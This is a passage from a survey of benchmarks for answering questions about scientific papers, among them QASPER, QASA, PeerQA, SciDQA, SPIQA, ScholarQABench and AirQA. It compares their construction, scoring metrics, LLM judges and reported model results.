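The best model for choosing evidence scored 39.4 on Evidence-F1, compared with 71.6 for humans. To find out how much this mattered, the researchers gave several models the marked evidence instead of the full paper. LED's score rose to 45.0. UnifiedQA, a larger model that could not take a whole paper as input, reached 67.2 on extractive questions, above the human score of 58.9. Much of the difficulty in 2021 was therefore in finding the right paragraphs, but scores on abstractive answers stayed below 30 even with the evidence supplied.

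#### What the model got wrong

Dasigi and colleagues then looked at 67 test answers that had scored below 0.10. Four were actually correct. Of the 55 remaining answers to extractive and abstractive questions, about a third wrongly said "unanswerable". Another 24% showed a lack of domain knowledge. For instance, the model answered "GRU", a type of neural network, when asked where else a method for reducing bias could apply. A fifth of the 55 were uninformative, such as "intrinsic geometry" in reply to a question about what the paper meant by that term.

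The answer "Rouge scores" belongs to a smaller group of errors (7%) that the researchers describe as lacking specificity. Answer-F1 gives both "Rouge scores" and "GRU" zero, although a teacher would give the first some credit.

### QASPER in long-document test suites

Within a year QASPER had become part of larger collections that test how well models handle long texts. *SCROLLS* (2022) combines it with six other datasets, after dropping 63 very short papers. Its test answers are private. *ZeroSCROLLS* (Shaham, Ivgi and colleagues, 2023) uses 500 of the questions to test models without training on the task. *LongBench* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2023) uses 200, on papers that average 3,619 words.

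In ZeroSCROLLS, Answer-F1 ranked two models differently from a manual check of correctness. Flan-UL2, an open model with 20 billion parameters, scored 56.9 and GPT-4 scored 50.7. But when Shaham and colleagues marked the answers to a sample of 100 questions as right or wrong, regardless of form, GPT-4 did better. It had tended to write complete answers where the prompt asked for a phrase, and the extra words lowered its precision. Comparing annotators with each other on the 500 ZeroSCROLLS questions gave a human score of 67.7, seven points above the original estimate, so the human score also depends on which questions are sampled.

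Researchers still use LongBench, mostly to study memory use. As a language model reads a text, it stores intermediate results for every token in a KV cache, which takes up a lot of memory when the text is long. Researchers compress the cache and check whether answers get worse. In *DropKV* (2026), Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scores 45.6 on QASPER with its full cache, slightly above the 43.3 that Bai and colleagues reported for GPT-3.5 in 2023. In *Behavior-Preserving KV Cache Compression* (2026), the score is 36.0 with the full cache and falls to between 24.7 and 32.8 under the heaviest compression, depending on the method. These scores are useful for comparing compression methods on one model, but they are weak evidence of how well the best current systems read papers.

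QASPER's inputs are also not very long by current standards. *LowRAM* (2026) excludes it from a test on inputs of more than 10,000 tokens, because at most 11 of the 200 QASPER questions in LongBench have inputs that long.

### Searching for the evidence

Researchers can also use QASPER's evidence labels to test a search method without having a model write answers, as *AttentionRetriever* (2026) does for searches within long documents. *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses the labels to check whether a system cites the right paragraphs after a program has shortened the paper.

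Kuehlkamp and colleagues tested whether section headings help a search. Adding any heading to the front of a passage changes how a retrieval model represents it, so they used headings from other papers as a placebo. They scored each method from 0 to 1, with higher scores for covering the marked evidence early in the first ten results. Real headings scored 0.016 higher than the placebo. Choosing a section first and then a passage within it scored 0.015 lower than searching all passages at once. These effects are small, but the dataset has over 4,000 usable questions, which is enough to detect them.

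Dasigi and colleagues designed the questions for a reader who already has the right paper. In *EGT-KG*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2026) instead made systems search 281 papers at once, which they consider more realistic. Five small models averaged 13.3 on Answer-F1 with no search, 15.9 with ordinary retrieval and 16.8 with a method that also uses a graph of related concepts. When the researchers specified which paper to search, one of the models, Gemma 2, scored 33.4 with ordinary retrieval and 36.7 with the graph, more than twice its scores when searching all 281 papers.

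Part of that gap comes from the questions. "What datasets do they use?" has no single answer across 281 papers, and anyone who wanted to know would say which paper they meant. Low scores in this setting are therefore weak evidence of poor retrieval.

Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, dealt with this by rewriting the questions. Their version, QASPER-MP, adds a short cue, such as an author's surname or two or three words from the title, and places the right paper among ten others. They also found that in an early version of one retrieval setup, about 44% of the models' citations pointed to titles or abstracts, which QASPER never counts as evidence. After they told the models to cite only the body of a paper and marked gaps in the text, Evidence-F1 rose by 4 to 15 points.

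### Replacing Answer-F1 with a language model

By 2026 some researchers had stopped relying on shared words to score answers. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) explains why, using a dataset of long conversations. If the reference answer is "Sweden", the answer "The country is Sweden" gets an F1 of 0.40, or 0.50 if the program removes "the", as QASPER's does. Changing only the instructions about how to answer raised one model's average F1 from 18.7 to 52.9. The paper therefore uses an LLM judge, a language model that marks the answers.

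Banerjee and colleagues kept Answer-F1 and added a judge. GPT-5 saw the question, all the reference answers and the system's answer, and gave 0, 0.5 or 1. They told it to be lenient about form and strict about content. These are the results, multiplied by 100, for models that read all 11 papers:

| Model | Answer-F1, answerable | Judge, answerable | Judge, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.9 | 60.5 | 8.3 |
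| GPT-5.5 | 47.1 | 67.1 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.8 | 69.7 | 50.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.6 | 59.2 | 58.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 49.1 | 65.8 | 50.0 |

There were only 38 answerable and 12 unanswerable questions, so a single answer can move the last column by eight points. Even so, the two measures give clearly different results. Over all 50 questions, GPT-5's Answer-F1 is 37.7, only four points above LED's 2021 score. GPT-5 had a harder task, since it had to find the right paper first, but that small gap still understates how much language models have improved at reading.

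The judge and Answer-F1 sometimes rank the setups differently, although Banerjee and colleagues write that the order is the same. In their results, GPT-5.5 had a higher Answer-F1 with three retrieved paragraphs, grouped by paper, than with all 11 papers (41.9 against 37.8), but its judge score was higher with all 11 papers (53.0 against 49.0).

Using a judge to score answers doesn't solve the problem of unanswerable questions, which distort the average just as they did in 2021. When retrieval misses the right paragraph, a cautious model answers "unanswerable", which sometimes happens to match the reference answer. With a plain list of three retrieved paragraphs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 37% of the answerable questions, twice as many as when it read everything. Its judge score was lower on answerable questions (51.3 against 59.2) but higher on unanswerable ones (83.3 against 58.3), so the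 overall scores were almost equal. The sample exaggerates this effect because 24% of its questions are unanswerable, compared with 10.2% of the answers in the full dataset.

Judges also make mistakes, and *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) uses QASPER as one of its datasets for testing how well they assess completeness. Answer-F1 is still used. *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026) trains models on a paper's content, then asks them questions about it without providing the paper. It reports precision and recall alongside F1 to distinguish padded answers from wrong ones. It scores only answerable questions, because a correct "unanswerable" would show that the model declined to answer, not that it remembered the paper.

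## QASA and its questions from readers and authors

For *QASA*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) let people read a paper before asking about it. QASPER's question writers saw only a title and an abstract, and many of their questions have answers of a few words. QASA has 1,798 question-answer pairs about papers on artificial intelligence and machine learning, with questions from both readers and the papers' own authors.

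Lee and colleagues start from dual process theory, a view in psychology that people reason in two stages. People first gather whatever seems related to a problem, then work through it consciously to reach a conclusion. The researchers argue that most question answering datasets test only the first stage, because a system that finds the right passage can copy the answer from it. They wanted questions that also require combining pieces of evidence or drawing an inference.

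### Three types of question

To find out what readers want to know, Lee and colleagues ran a think-aloud study, in which people say what they are thinking as they do a task. Ten people read papers and asked 127 questions, and by the researchers' analysis 67% of these required both stages of reasoning. The researchers then adapted a classification from research on education to define three types of question:

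| Type | What it asks for | Example | Share of QASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | A check on a claim, or a basic fact close to the wording of the question | Which metrics measured audio quality in an experiment? | 30.7% |
| Testing | A definition, an example, a quantity or a comparison, which helps readers connect the text to what they already know | What does "non-factoid" mean? | 30.0% |
| Deep | A cause, consequence, goal, method or reason | Why would people want to customize websites? | 39.4% |

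Despite the name, testing questions are not exam questions. The distinction between the types is sometimes unclear. Lee and colleagues give an example of a deep question about which metrics two experiments used, though it looks much like the surface question in the table. Still, when two experts checked 100 questions, they agreed with 89% of the labels, and they agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.91).

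### Who asked the questions

Twenty-six graduate students and freelancers wrote the readers' questions. They chose papers they wanted to read, 89% of which were new to them. Lee and colleagues asked them to read either a whole paper or only certain sections, to imitate different reading habits. They suggested writing about 15 questions per paper, with at least one for each subsection read and a balance among the three types. Readers also marked the sentence that prompted each question.

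Seventeen authors wrote questions about their own papers. The researchers asked them only for testing and deep questions, hoping for challenging questions like those an expert reviewer might raise.

The 39.4% share of deep questions therefore reflects these instructions and can't show how often readers ask such questions on their own. Baumgärtner, Briscoe and Gurevych (2025) object more generally in *PeerQA* that recruited annotators may ask questions nobody would naturally ask. A quota for each question type and subsection makes that more likely. The authors who wrote questions also already knew the answers, a problem Dasigi and colleagues had designed QASPER to avoid.

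Papers from one of QASA's two source collections had to have more than 100 citations, and the questions cover famous papers such as the one that introduced BERT, a language model from Google. A recent language model may be able to answer questions about these papers from memory. QASA is also small. *PeerQA* counts 113 papers in it, and *SPIQA* (2024), a dataset about figures and tables in papers, counts 112. *SPIQA* also reports that QASA's questions do not require understanding complex figures.

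### From ten paragraphs to an answer

A separate group of 28 people who had passed an exam answered the readers' questions. They earned about $63 per paper, compared with $28 for the question writers, which gives some idea of how much more work the answers took.

For each question, they saw the full paper, the name of the section that had prompted the question, and the ten paragraphs that an embedding model ranked as most relevant. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The answerers then worked in steps:

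1. They decided whether each of the ten paragraphs contained evidence. If none did, they could look for evidence elsewhere in the paper.
2. For each paragraph they kept, they wrote an "evidential rationale", a short note of what it contributed. This could be the main answer, an elaboration of it or useful background.
3. They composed a final answer from the rationales, and recorded whether this had required combining them or only simplifying the text.

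One question asks which neural networks a paper used to test DeepFool, a method for tricking image classifiers. The answerer listed six classifiers in one rationale and noted in another that the paper mentions eight. The final answer names the six and points out that the paper's conclusion claims eight. This is only a surface question, but a system that copied either passage would have missed the discrepancy.

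Answerable questions have 1.67 rationales on average, with a maximum of nine. Surprisingly, surface questions have slightly more (1.73) than deep ones (1.63), but deep questions more often require combining rationales. Overall, 49.6% of answers required this. Of those answers, 44.6% were to deep questions, 29.0% to testing questions and 26.4% to surface questions. Given how common each type is, this means that roughly 56% of deep questions, 48% of testing questions and 43% of surface questions required it. These differences are in the expected direction, but a question's type is a poor guide to whether its answer requires combining rationales.

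Experts who checked 100 answers judged 90% of them correct and 87% well grounded in the paper. The QASPER researchers had judged only 75.8% of their sampled answers correct.

The evidence labels are less reliable than the answers. Answerers were supposed to look beyond the ten suggested paragraphs only when none of them helped, so a useful paragraph that the embedding model ranked eleventh could easily go unmarked. This gap would hardly affect the score of Lee and colleagues' system, which also starts from the top ten paragraphs ranked by an OpenAI embedding model. A system that searches differently could lose points for finding good evidence that the answerers had not looked at.

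#### How long the answers are

*SciDQA* (Singh, Sarkar and Cohan, 2024) compares QASA with other datasets of questions about papers. QASA's answers average 45, presumably in words, while QASPER's average 18. Only 1.6% of QASA's answers have fewer than five words, compared with 40% of QASPER's. QASA is therefore much closer to long-form question answering, although its answers are only about a third as long as those in ELI5.

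Longer answers do not always involve more reasoning. Singh and colleagues found that 52% of QASA's answers share more than 80% of their words with a passage in the paper, which fits the answerers' report that about half needed only simplification. They also found that 30% of the question-answer pairs draw only on introductions and abstracts, so people who could read the whole paper did not always ask about the rest of it.

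### Three subtasks and the full run

The benchmark divides the task into the same steps the answerers followed. In associative selection, a system picks the paragraphs that contain evidence and is scored on precision and recall. In rationale generation, it writes a note on each paragraph, and in systematic composition, it turns the notes into an answer. ROUGE compares the notes and the answer with those the answerers wrote.

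Lee and colleagues scored each subtask separately by giving the system the correct human-made input. To test composition, for example, they gave it the answerer's rationales. In the full run, each step used the previous step's output, so an early mistake could affect every later step.

Their main system was FLAN-T5, an open model from Google with 3 billion parameters. QASA has no training set, so they fine-tuned the model on data from QASPER, ELI5 and ASQA, and on examples written by InstructGPT, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters. InstructGPT was also the main competitor. These are the results from 2023, with precision and recall for selection and ROUGE-1 for everything else:

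| System | Selection, precision | Selection, recall | Rationales | Composition | Full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5 without fine-tuning | 37.5 | 38.6 | 20.3 | 40.9 | 22.5 |
| FLAN-T5 with fine-tuning | 37.1 | 60.0 | 27.6 | 45.6 | 32.2 |
| InstructGPT | 31.8 | 52.0 | 41.3 | 47.3 | 27.1 |

InstructGPT did better on both writing subtasks, and far better on rationales, but scored five points lower on the full run, probably partly because it selected worse paragraphs. When the researchers read its low-scoring answers, they found that it had also often declined to answer.

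All the systems were weak at selection. Fewer than two of every ten paragraphs usually contain evidence, so choosing at random would give a precision of about 17%, and the fine-tuned model's precision was only slightly more than double that. Composition scores are high because the same person wrote the rationales and the reference answer, so a system can score well by keeping most of the wording it receives.

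The training data made a large difference. FLAN-T5 scored 49.0 on composition after training only on ASQA, but 33.2 after training only on ELI5, which was lower than its score without fine-tuning. Li and colleagues later found a similar effect when they trained a model to reproduce ELI5's answers, though they measured it with ratings from GPT-4.

#### Whether the rationales help

When the researchers removed the rationale step, so that FLAN-T5 wrote its answer directly from the selected paragraphs, its ROUGE-1 in the full run fell from 32.2 to 27.7. They conclude that writing rationales is critical to performance.

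The drop is large, but QASA tested it on only one small model. The answerers also wrote their reference answers from short notes, so a system that works the same way may share more words with those answers even if it is no more accurate. An expert comparison of answers with and without the rationale step would have settled this, but QASA used its experts to compare FLAN-T5 with InstructGPT.

### What experts preferred

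Nine experts compared answers from the fine-tuned FLAN-T5 and InstructGPT to 100 questions, with three experts judging each pair. They chose the better answer on each of four criteria, and a tie gave each system half a point. FLAN-T5 tended to win on completeness and groundedness (how well the paper supports the answer), while InstructGPT tended to win on fluency and specificity.

Lee and colleagues describe their system's two wins as consistent with its higher ROUGE scores, but InstructGPT's two wins are inconsistent with those scores. The experts gave no overall verdict, so the comparison does not show which system's answers readers would prefer.

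An example in the paper shows how a specific answer can mislead. BERT learns by guessing hidden words, and one question asks what share of tokens its training hides. According to the evidence, the training picks 15% of the tokens and hides 80% of those, so the answer is 12%. FLAN-T5 answered 80%. Its rationale had mentioned both percentages, but the model left out the 15% when it composed the answer. InstructGPT answered 15% and added a ratio of 1 to 6.4, which it had worked out for a text of 512 tokens. This answer is also wrong, but it looks more precise than FLAN-T5's.

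### Fifty answers with low scores

Lee and colleagues also read 50 answers from each system with a ROUGE-L below 10 out of 100, which is roughly the bottom quarter. They left out questions that the paper does not answer. This is what they found:

| Finding | InstructGPT | Fine-tuned FLAN-T5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, but worded differently from the reference | 26% | 24% |
| Reference answer was wrong | 10% | 10% |
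| Said that it could not find an answer | 48% | 0% |
| Irrelevant to the question | 8% | 44% |
| Gave evidence but no explicit answer | 0% | 8% |
| Not supported by the paper | 6% | 6% |
| Incomplete | 2% | 8% |

The researchers count the first two rows as correct answers, which gives 36% for InstructGPT and 34% for FLAN-T5. If these samples are typical, about 9% of all answers are correct but score near the bottom of the scale. Most of these are worded differently from the reference answer. Wrong references make up 10% of the sample, no higher than the rate the experts found across QASA's answers.

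The two systems' remaining errors are very different. InstructGPT typically failed by saying that it could not find the information, so readers would at least know to look elsewhere. FLAN-T5 typically failed by writing something that was based on the paper but did not answer the question, which a reader in a hurry might not notice. ROUGE gives both failures a score near zero, so a benchmark that relies on it can't help anyone choose between the systems.

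FLAN-T5 never declined to answer because its training data contained no examples of declining. This helps on answerable questions, but it also leaves the model with no way to identify unanswerable ones.

### The corrected release

The QASA paper reports that 12% of the questions have no rationales and are therefore unanswerable, which would be about 216 questions. After submitting the paper, Lee and colleagues found "noisy cases" that the source papers do not answer, and they released a new version that separates 244 unanswerable questions from 1,554 answerable ones. The original file with all 1,798 questions is still available.

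The split lets researchers score the two groups separately, which QASPER's results show is necessary. It also means "QASA" can now refer to different sets of questions. Singh and colleagues describe the version with 1,554 questions, *PeerQA* and *SPIQA* describe the one with 1,798, and *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) uses 1,375.

### Later results

Asai and colleagues also changed the task by withholding the paper, so systems had to answer from memory or by searching a large collection of open-access papers. GPT-4o scored 21.2 on ROUGE-L from memory and 18.3 with retrieved passages. The best system, a version of Llama 3.1 with a more elaborate search and several rounds of revision, scored 23.4. All three scores are below the 24.5 that FLAN-T5 reached in 2023, when it was given the right paper.

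Many of QASA's questions refer to "the authors" or "the proposed method" and make little sense to a system that doesn't know which paper they are about. GPT-4o's ROUGE-L scores are therefore not good evidence that it reads papers worse than a small model from 2023. Retrieval also raised GPT-4o's citation score, which reflects whether the cited passages support the answer, from 0 to 53.6, an improvement that ROUGE-L does not measure.

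In *SF-RAG*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) returned to searching within the paper. They compared seven retrieval methods, all with GPT-4o-mini writing the answers. Ordinary retrieval scored 39.4 on ROUGE-1. Their own method, which uses the paper's section headings to decide where to look, scored 42.5, ten points above the fine-tuned FLAN-T5. The stronger language model probably accounts for most of that ten-point gain, since ordinary retrieval was already seven points above FLAN-T5.

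Their results also cast doubt on using QASA's evidence labels to compare retrieval methods. Evidence-F1 ranged only from 11.0 to 15.1 across the seven methods, while Answer-F1 ranged from 23.4 to 41.7. GraphRAG, which searches a graph of the concepts in a paper, scored slightly higher than ordinary retrieval on evidence (12.9 against 12.6) but 12 points lower on answers.

Some other figures in *SF-RAG* should be read with caution. *SF-RAG* uses entropy to measure how widely the retrieved text is spread over a paper's sections. By its formula, entropy cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of sections. The papers in the study have about 18 headings on average, which would allow a maximum of about 4.2 using base-2 logarithms. The reported value for ordinary retrieval on QASA is 9.75, which would require more than 800 sections.

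## Later scientific benchmarks, from one paper to many

People recruited for the task wrote the questions in QASPER and QASA. PeerQA and SciDQA instead draw on peer review, in which experts assessing a paper for a conference or journal ask its authors about anything they find unclear or doubtful. Some venues publish these exchanges. Other recent benchmarks go beyond the text of a single paper, with questions about its figures and tables or questions that require reading several papers.

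### Questions from peer reviews

Baumgärtner and colleagues built PeerQA from public reviews, mostly of papers on machine learning and NLP, with about 10% from other fields such as geoscience and public health. They extracted all 17,910 sentences that ended in a question mark. Many made no sense outside the review, so they used InstructGPT to rewrite each one using the three sentences before it, and to split up questions that combined several. They then removed rhetorical questions, remarks about typos and faulty rewrites, which left 12,546 questions.

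They emailed the papers' authors and asked them to volunteer answers. Authors responded to 579 questions about 208 papers, less than 5% of the total. For each question, they highlighted the relevant passages in the published PDF, then wrote an answer in their own words or marked the question as unanswerable. Not everyone completed every step, so 414 questions have marked evidence, 336 have a written answer, and 267 have both.

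The reviewers had read an earlier draft, so a question is answerable only if the authors revised the paper in response or the reviewer had missed something. For 112 questions (19%), the published paper contains no answer. This can happen when authors reply to a reviewer but never add the explanation to the paper.

A paper's authors know it best, but some of their answers contain information that isn't in the paper, so no system could find it by reading. Baumgärtner and colleagues therefore compare a system's answer with three texts: the author's answer, a rephrasing of it by GPT-4, and the marked paragraphs. They use ROUGE-L; AlignScore, a model that estimates how well a text supports each sentence of an answer; and Prometheus 2, an open LLM judge that rates correctness from 1 to 5.

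To find out what low scores mean, the researchers read 80 of the lowest-scoring answers from GPT-3.5, which had been given the marked evidence. They judged 44% of these answers correct and another 12.5% partly correct, while only 10% contained reasoning errors. Good answers could end up in the sample because a low score on a single measure was enough to include them. Another measure placed 91% of the correct answers in the top half. This is a reason to use several measures, though it doesn't show which one to trust when they disagree.

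PeerQA scores the search for evidence separately, using mean reciprocal rank. A question scores 1 if the first relevant paragraph is first in the system's list, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on. The best retrieval models averaged 0.48. Adding the paper's title before each paragraph usually helped, which is odd because every paragraph in a paper gets the same title. The researchers conclude that paragraphs need context, but they did not test an irrelevant title as a control. Kuehlkamp and colleagues later ran that kind of test with headings on QASPER.

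Most of the language models wrote better answers from a few retrieved paragraphs than from the whole paper. The exception was GPT-4o, the strongest of them, whose correctness ratings rose as it received more text. Searching within a single paper may therefore help mainly weaker models.

#### Taking the answers from the discussion

Singh and colleagues avoided the problem of unanswered emails by using replies that authors had already written. Their dataset, SciDQA, has 2,937 question-answer pairs on 576 machine learning papers. It comes from OpenReview, a website where some conferences publish reviews and the authors' responses. A Google language model extracted 26,085 pairs from these discussions. Two of the researchers then went through 7,000 of the pairs and kept 42%, rewriting the answers in the third person and adding context to questions that needed it.

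SciDQA's answers average 105 words, more than twice the average in QASA, so they are closer in length to ELI5's than those in QASA or QASPER are. They are also harder to copy from the paper, since only 25% share more than 80% of their words with a passage in it, half the proportion in QASA. About 14% of the questions require a table, 11% another paper, and 10% an appendix or supplement.

These answers have two weaknesses as references. An author replying to a reviewer also wants the paper accepted, and so has a reason to present it favourably. Marking evidence is also expensive, so Singh and colleagues did it for only some of the questions, and most answers have no marked passage to support them.

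SciDQA's overall score is the average of six numbers. Three measure similarity to the author's answer: an average of ROUGE scores, BERTScore and BLEURT, another measure based on a language model. The other three are ratings from LLM judges, which mark relevance, accuracy, completeness and conciseness. These are the results for GPT-4o, all out of 100:

| What GPT-4o received | ROUGE | Average of three judges | Overall score |
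|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 9.0 | 63.4 | 48.5 |
| Question, title and abstract | 11.7 | 66.1 | 50.6 |
| Question and three retrieved passages | 28.5 | 53.1 | 46.6 |
| Question and full paper | 26.2 | 66.8 | 54.0 |

A high score on SciDQA is weak evidence that a model worked from the paper, because the judges rated answers written without the paper almost as highly as answers written with it. Providing the full paper raised the overall score by 5.5 points, and about half of that gain came from ROUGE. Singh and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have been trained on the papers, or even on their OpenReview discussions. The judges may also have given credit for plausible answers that any expert in the field could write.

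Some of the comparisons for other models seem to contain an error. The largest reported gain from adding the full paper is 25 points, for a small open model called Vicuna. But in the question-only results for Vicuna and several other models, BLEURT and BERTScore are listed as values like 0.3 and 0.4, while the rest of the table uses values like 30 and 40. If those scores are on a scale of 0 to 1, Vicuna's real gain is about 14 points, and a 14-point gain for another model, Falcon, disappears.

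The researchers also answered 28 of the questions themselves and compared their answers with GPT-4's. They preferred the human answer 29% of the time and GPT-4's 21% of the time, called 32% ties, and rejected both answers in the remaining 18%. GPT-4 mostly won on papers outside the human writer's own area of machine learning, so general expertise in the field isn't always enough to answer these questions.

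### Questions about figures and tables

About 7% of SciDQA's questions depend on a figure, but the models that Singh and colleagues tested saw only the captions. *SPIQA* has 270,194 questions about the figures and tables themselves in 25,859 computer science papers. People could not have written that many at a reasonable cost, so Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, wrote almost all of them. It received one figure or table at a time, with the passages that mention it, and produced a question, an answer and a rationale.

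SPIQA checked only the 666 questions in its main test set, after discarding about 11% of the candidates. To get questions written by people, it also took 228 from QASA and 493 from QASPER whose evidence refers to a figure or table. The generated answers average 15 words, so SPIQA mostly tests reading charts and tables, with little long-form writing.

Its main contribution to evaluation is a measure called L3Score. GPT-4o sees the question, the reference answer and the system's answer, and has to say in one word whether the two answers mean the same. L3Score uses the probabilities that GPT-4o assigns to the words "yes" and "no":

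L3Score = p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no))

If p(yes) is 0.72 and p(no) is 0.08, the score is 0.90. A judge that gives yes and no similar probabilities therefore produces a score near 0.5, and nobody has to define what a 3 out of 5 means.

L3Score separates systems that ROUGE-L rates almost equally. On the main test set, the small open model LLaVA 1.5 scored 34.7 on ROUGE-L and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 35.5, but their L3Scores were 13.9 and 53.5.

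GPT-4o had the best L3Score on the main test set, 64.0, but scored only 46.2 and 46.7 on the questions taken from QASA and QASPER. Every leading model showed a similar drop. Giving GPT-4o the full text of the paper raised those two scores by less than two points, so missing text explains little of the drop. People's questions seem harder than a language model's, or their answers harder to match. Testing only on generated questions would overstate how well these systems answer readers' questions.

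### Questions that need many papers

A researcher who wants to know what a field has found can't begin with a paper already in hand. Asai and colleagues built ScholarQABench to test OpenScholar, a system that searches 45 million open-access papers and writes an answer with citations. Besides three older datasets about single papers, including QASA, the benchmark has 2,967 new questions in four sets:

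| Set | Questions | Material for marking the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 100 | List of points that an answer should contain |
| Biomedicine | 1,451 | None |
| Neuroscience | 1,308 | None |
| Several fields | 108 | Answer written by an expert |

For the 93% of new questions that have no reference answer, Asai and colleagues score only the citations. They check whether each statement that needs a source has one that supports it, and whether each citation is relevant and necessary.

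The askers were qualified, but they wrote their questions at the researchers' request. Those in biomedicine and neuroscience chose papers from their own field and wrote questions that a scientist "might reasonably ask". For the set of 108, PhD students and postdocs wrote both the questions and the answers, using ordinary search engines but no language models. Each question and its answer took 56 minutes on average.

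#### Marking a long answer

The 100 computer science questions have the most detailed marking scheme. For each one, annotators who had not asked the question searched the web and listed the essential and optional "key ingredients" of a good answer. The average list has 4.4 ingredients, each with supporting quotes. The annotators could revise their lists after seeing answers from four AI systems, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

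A language model marks each answer. The ingredients count for 60% of the score, and general qualities (length, expertise, citations and the use of excerpts) count for 40%. An answer that earns 80% of the marks for ingredients and 30% of the general marks scores 60, the same as one that earns 50% and 75%, although the first contains much more of what the experts were looking for.

To check whether the lists were reliable, the researchers had two annotators each write lists for the same ten questions. They scored the four systems' answers with both sets of lists and measured how well the scores correlated. The correlation averaged 0.79 for the full score and 0.60 for the ingredients alone. The first figure is higher partly because the general marks do not depend on who wrote the list. Both figures are rough because each question had only four answers.

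When Asai and colleagues used this scheme, GPT-4o scored 45.0 without search and 57.7 as part of OpenScholar. Without search, 79% of the papers it cited in computer science and 95% of those in biomedicine did not exist. These results are from 2024, but they explain why the benchmark gives so much weight to citations.

Sixteen experts also compared machine-written answers to the other 108 questions with answers written by people. They preferred OpenScholar with GPT-4o 70% of the time and rated it equal another 7%. Its answers were 2.4 times as long as the human ones, so the researchers had GPT-4o shorten 50 of them to about the same length. The experts still preferred the shortened answers or called a tie in 75% of cases, which suggests that length was not the main reason for their preference. Each human answer was what one expert could write in about an hour, so the results do not show how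 OpenScholar compares with a published review article.

#### Newer systems on the same questions

*Ai2 Scholar QA* (Singh, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a free system from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which also helped build OpenScholar and the benchmark. Scholar QA searches abstracts and full papers and keeps the 50 most relevant passages. A language model then picks out quotes, groups them by theme and writes a report one section at a time.

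The researchers tested it on the 100 computer science questions, along with other search systems and several language models that answered from memory. They report the ingredient score separately from the overall score:

| System | Ingredients | Overall score | Citation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from memory | 61.5 | 55.9 | – |
| o3-mini, from memory | 60.6 | 50.2 | – |
| Scholar QA with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.0 | 61.9 | 48.1 |
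| STORM | 54.2 | 59.5 | 40.2 |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 49.3 | 53.5 | 25.9 |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 38.7 | 52.8 | 25.2 |
| PaperQA2 | 38.7 | 51.4 | 25.3 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered slightly more of the experts' points, or "ingredients", without retrieval than it did as part of Scholar QA. Scholar QA ranked first overall because of the general marks, which reward citations and excerpts. The effect is stronger lower in the table, where o3-mini scored 22 points higher than Perplexity on ingredients but lower overall. Rewarding citations makes sense because readers need them to check an answer, but the overall score doesn't show whether a system's answers have better content or only better documentation.

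The lists may be part of the explanation. More than 30% of them require background information that the question might not call for, and language models can supply it without searching. After noticing this, the Scholar QA team changed their system to begin every report with an introduction or background section. This may well help readers, but it was also a way to earn marks. The scores in the table come from the changed version.

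The scores are also less precise than they look. OpenScholar with GPT-4o scored 57.7 in its original paper and 53.5 here, which Singh, Chang and colleagues attribute to variation between runs of the LLM judge. That difference is larger than Scholar QA's lead over STORM. Using a newer version of GPT-4o as the judge raised the scores but didn't change the ranking. Comparing a new system's score with an older one from another paper is therefore of little use unless the same judge marked both.

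Valyu, a company that sells search tools for AI systems, advertises a new best result on these questions, but it is even harder to compare with others because the system sees the grading criteria before it answers. The system turns each question's list of ingredients into an outline, with a required section for every point, and then fills in the outline. Valyu calls this the biggest reason for its improvement. A real user's question would not come with such a list.

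Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) announces that *Nature* has accepted the OpenScholar paper. It also reports that the benchmark's computer science questions have developed into ScholarQA-CS2, which is now part of a larger test suite called AstaBench. Results on the two versions should not be mixed.

### Answers that a program can check

A benchmark can avoid an unreliable judge by asking questions whose answers can be checked without one. For *AirQA*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025) had 26 students with expertise in artificial intelligence (AI) write questions about papers that interested them, and added 240 questions from an earlier dataset on finding papers. The benchmark has 1,246 questions over a collection of 13,956 papers. Some questions concern one paper, some concern several, some ask which paper fits a description, and the rest ask for a detail from a paper that the system must first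 find.

Each question specifies the form of its answer. One asks which of a 2023 conference's papers on turning text into database queries achieved the best accuracy on a certain test. The answer must be a list with the paper's title and the accuracy to three decimal places. Each question has its own scoring rule, built from 19 small programs with adjustable settings, such as whether the order of a list matters. The score is either 1 or 0, so a system that finds the right paper but reports the wrong accuracy scores 0.

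Judging by the reported averages, about 71% of the questions need only exact checks. GPT-4o mini grades the answers to the rest, including the long ones, because a correct answer can take many forms. It has special instructions for cases such as mathematical formulas, and it agreed with human markers on about 83% of 66 examples.

AirQA's exact checks make it hard to score well with a merely plausible answer. GPT-4o scored only 4.4% on AirQA when given only the question, while judges gave its question-only answers on SciDQA 63.4 out of 100. The two benchmarks contain different questions, but much of the gap probably comes from the scoring, because a general answer can sound good to a judge without containing the right number.

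A single search for relevant passages raised GPT-4o's score to 18.3%, and letting it search repeatedly, in both the text and a database of the papers, raised it to 36.0%. The best model with this setup was Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 44.1%:

| Type of question | Gemini 2.5 Pro, correct answers |
|---|---|
| Finding a paper from a description | 67.0% |
| Detail from one paper | 51.9% |
| Finding a paper, then answering a question about it | 40.5% |
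| Comparing or connecting several papers | 18.6% |

Questions about several papers were by far the hardest, partly because they often have several parts, and an answer must get all of them right. The models tested date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages are a poor guide to what the best systems can do at the end of 2026. GPT-4o's score of 13.2% when reading papers directly is also less discouraging given that Huang and colleagues cut the text off at 5,000 tokens, less than half the length of an average paper in PeerQA.

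#### Scoring each stage

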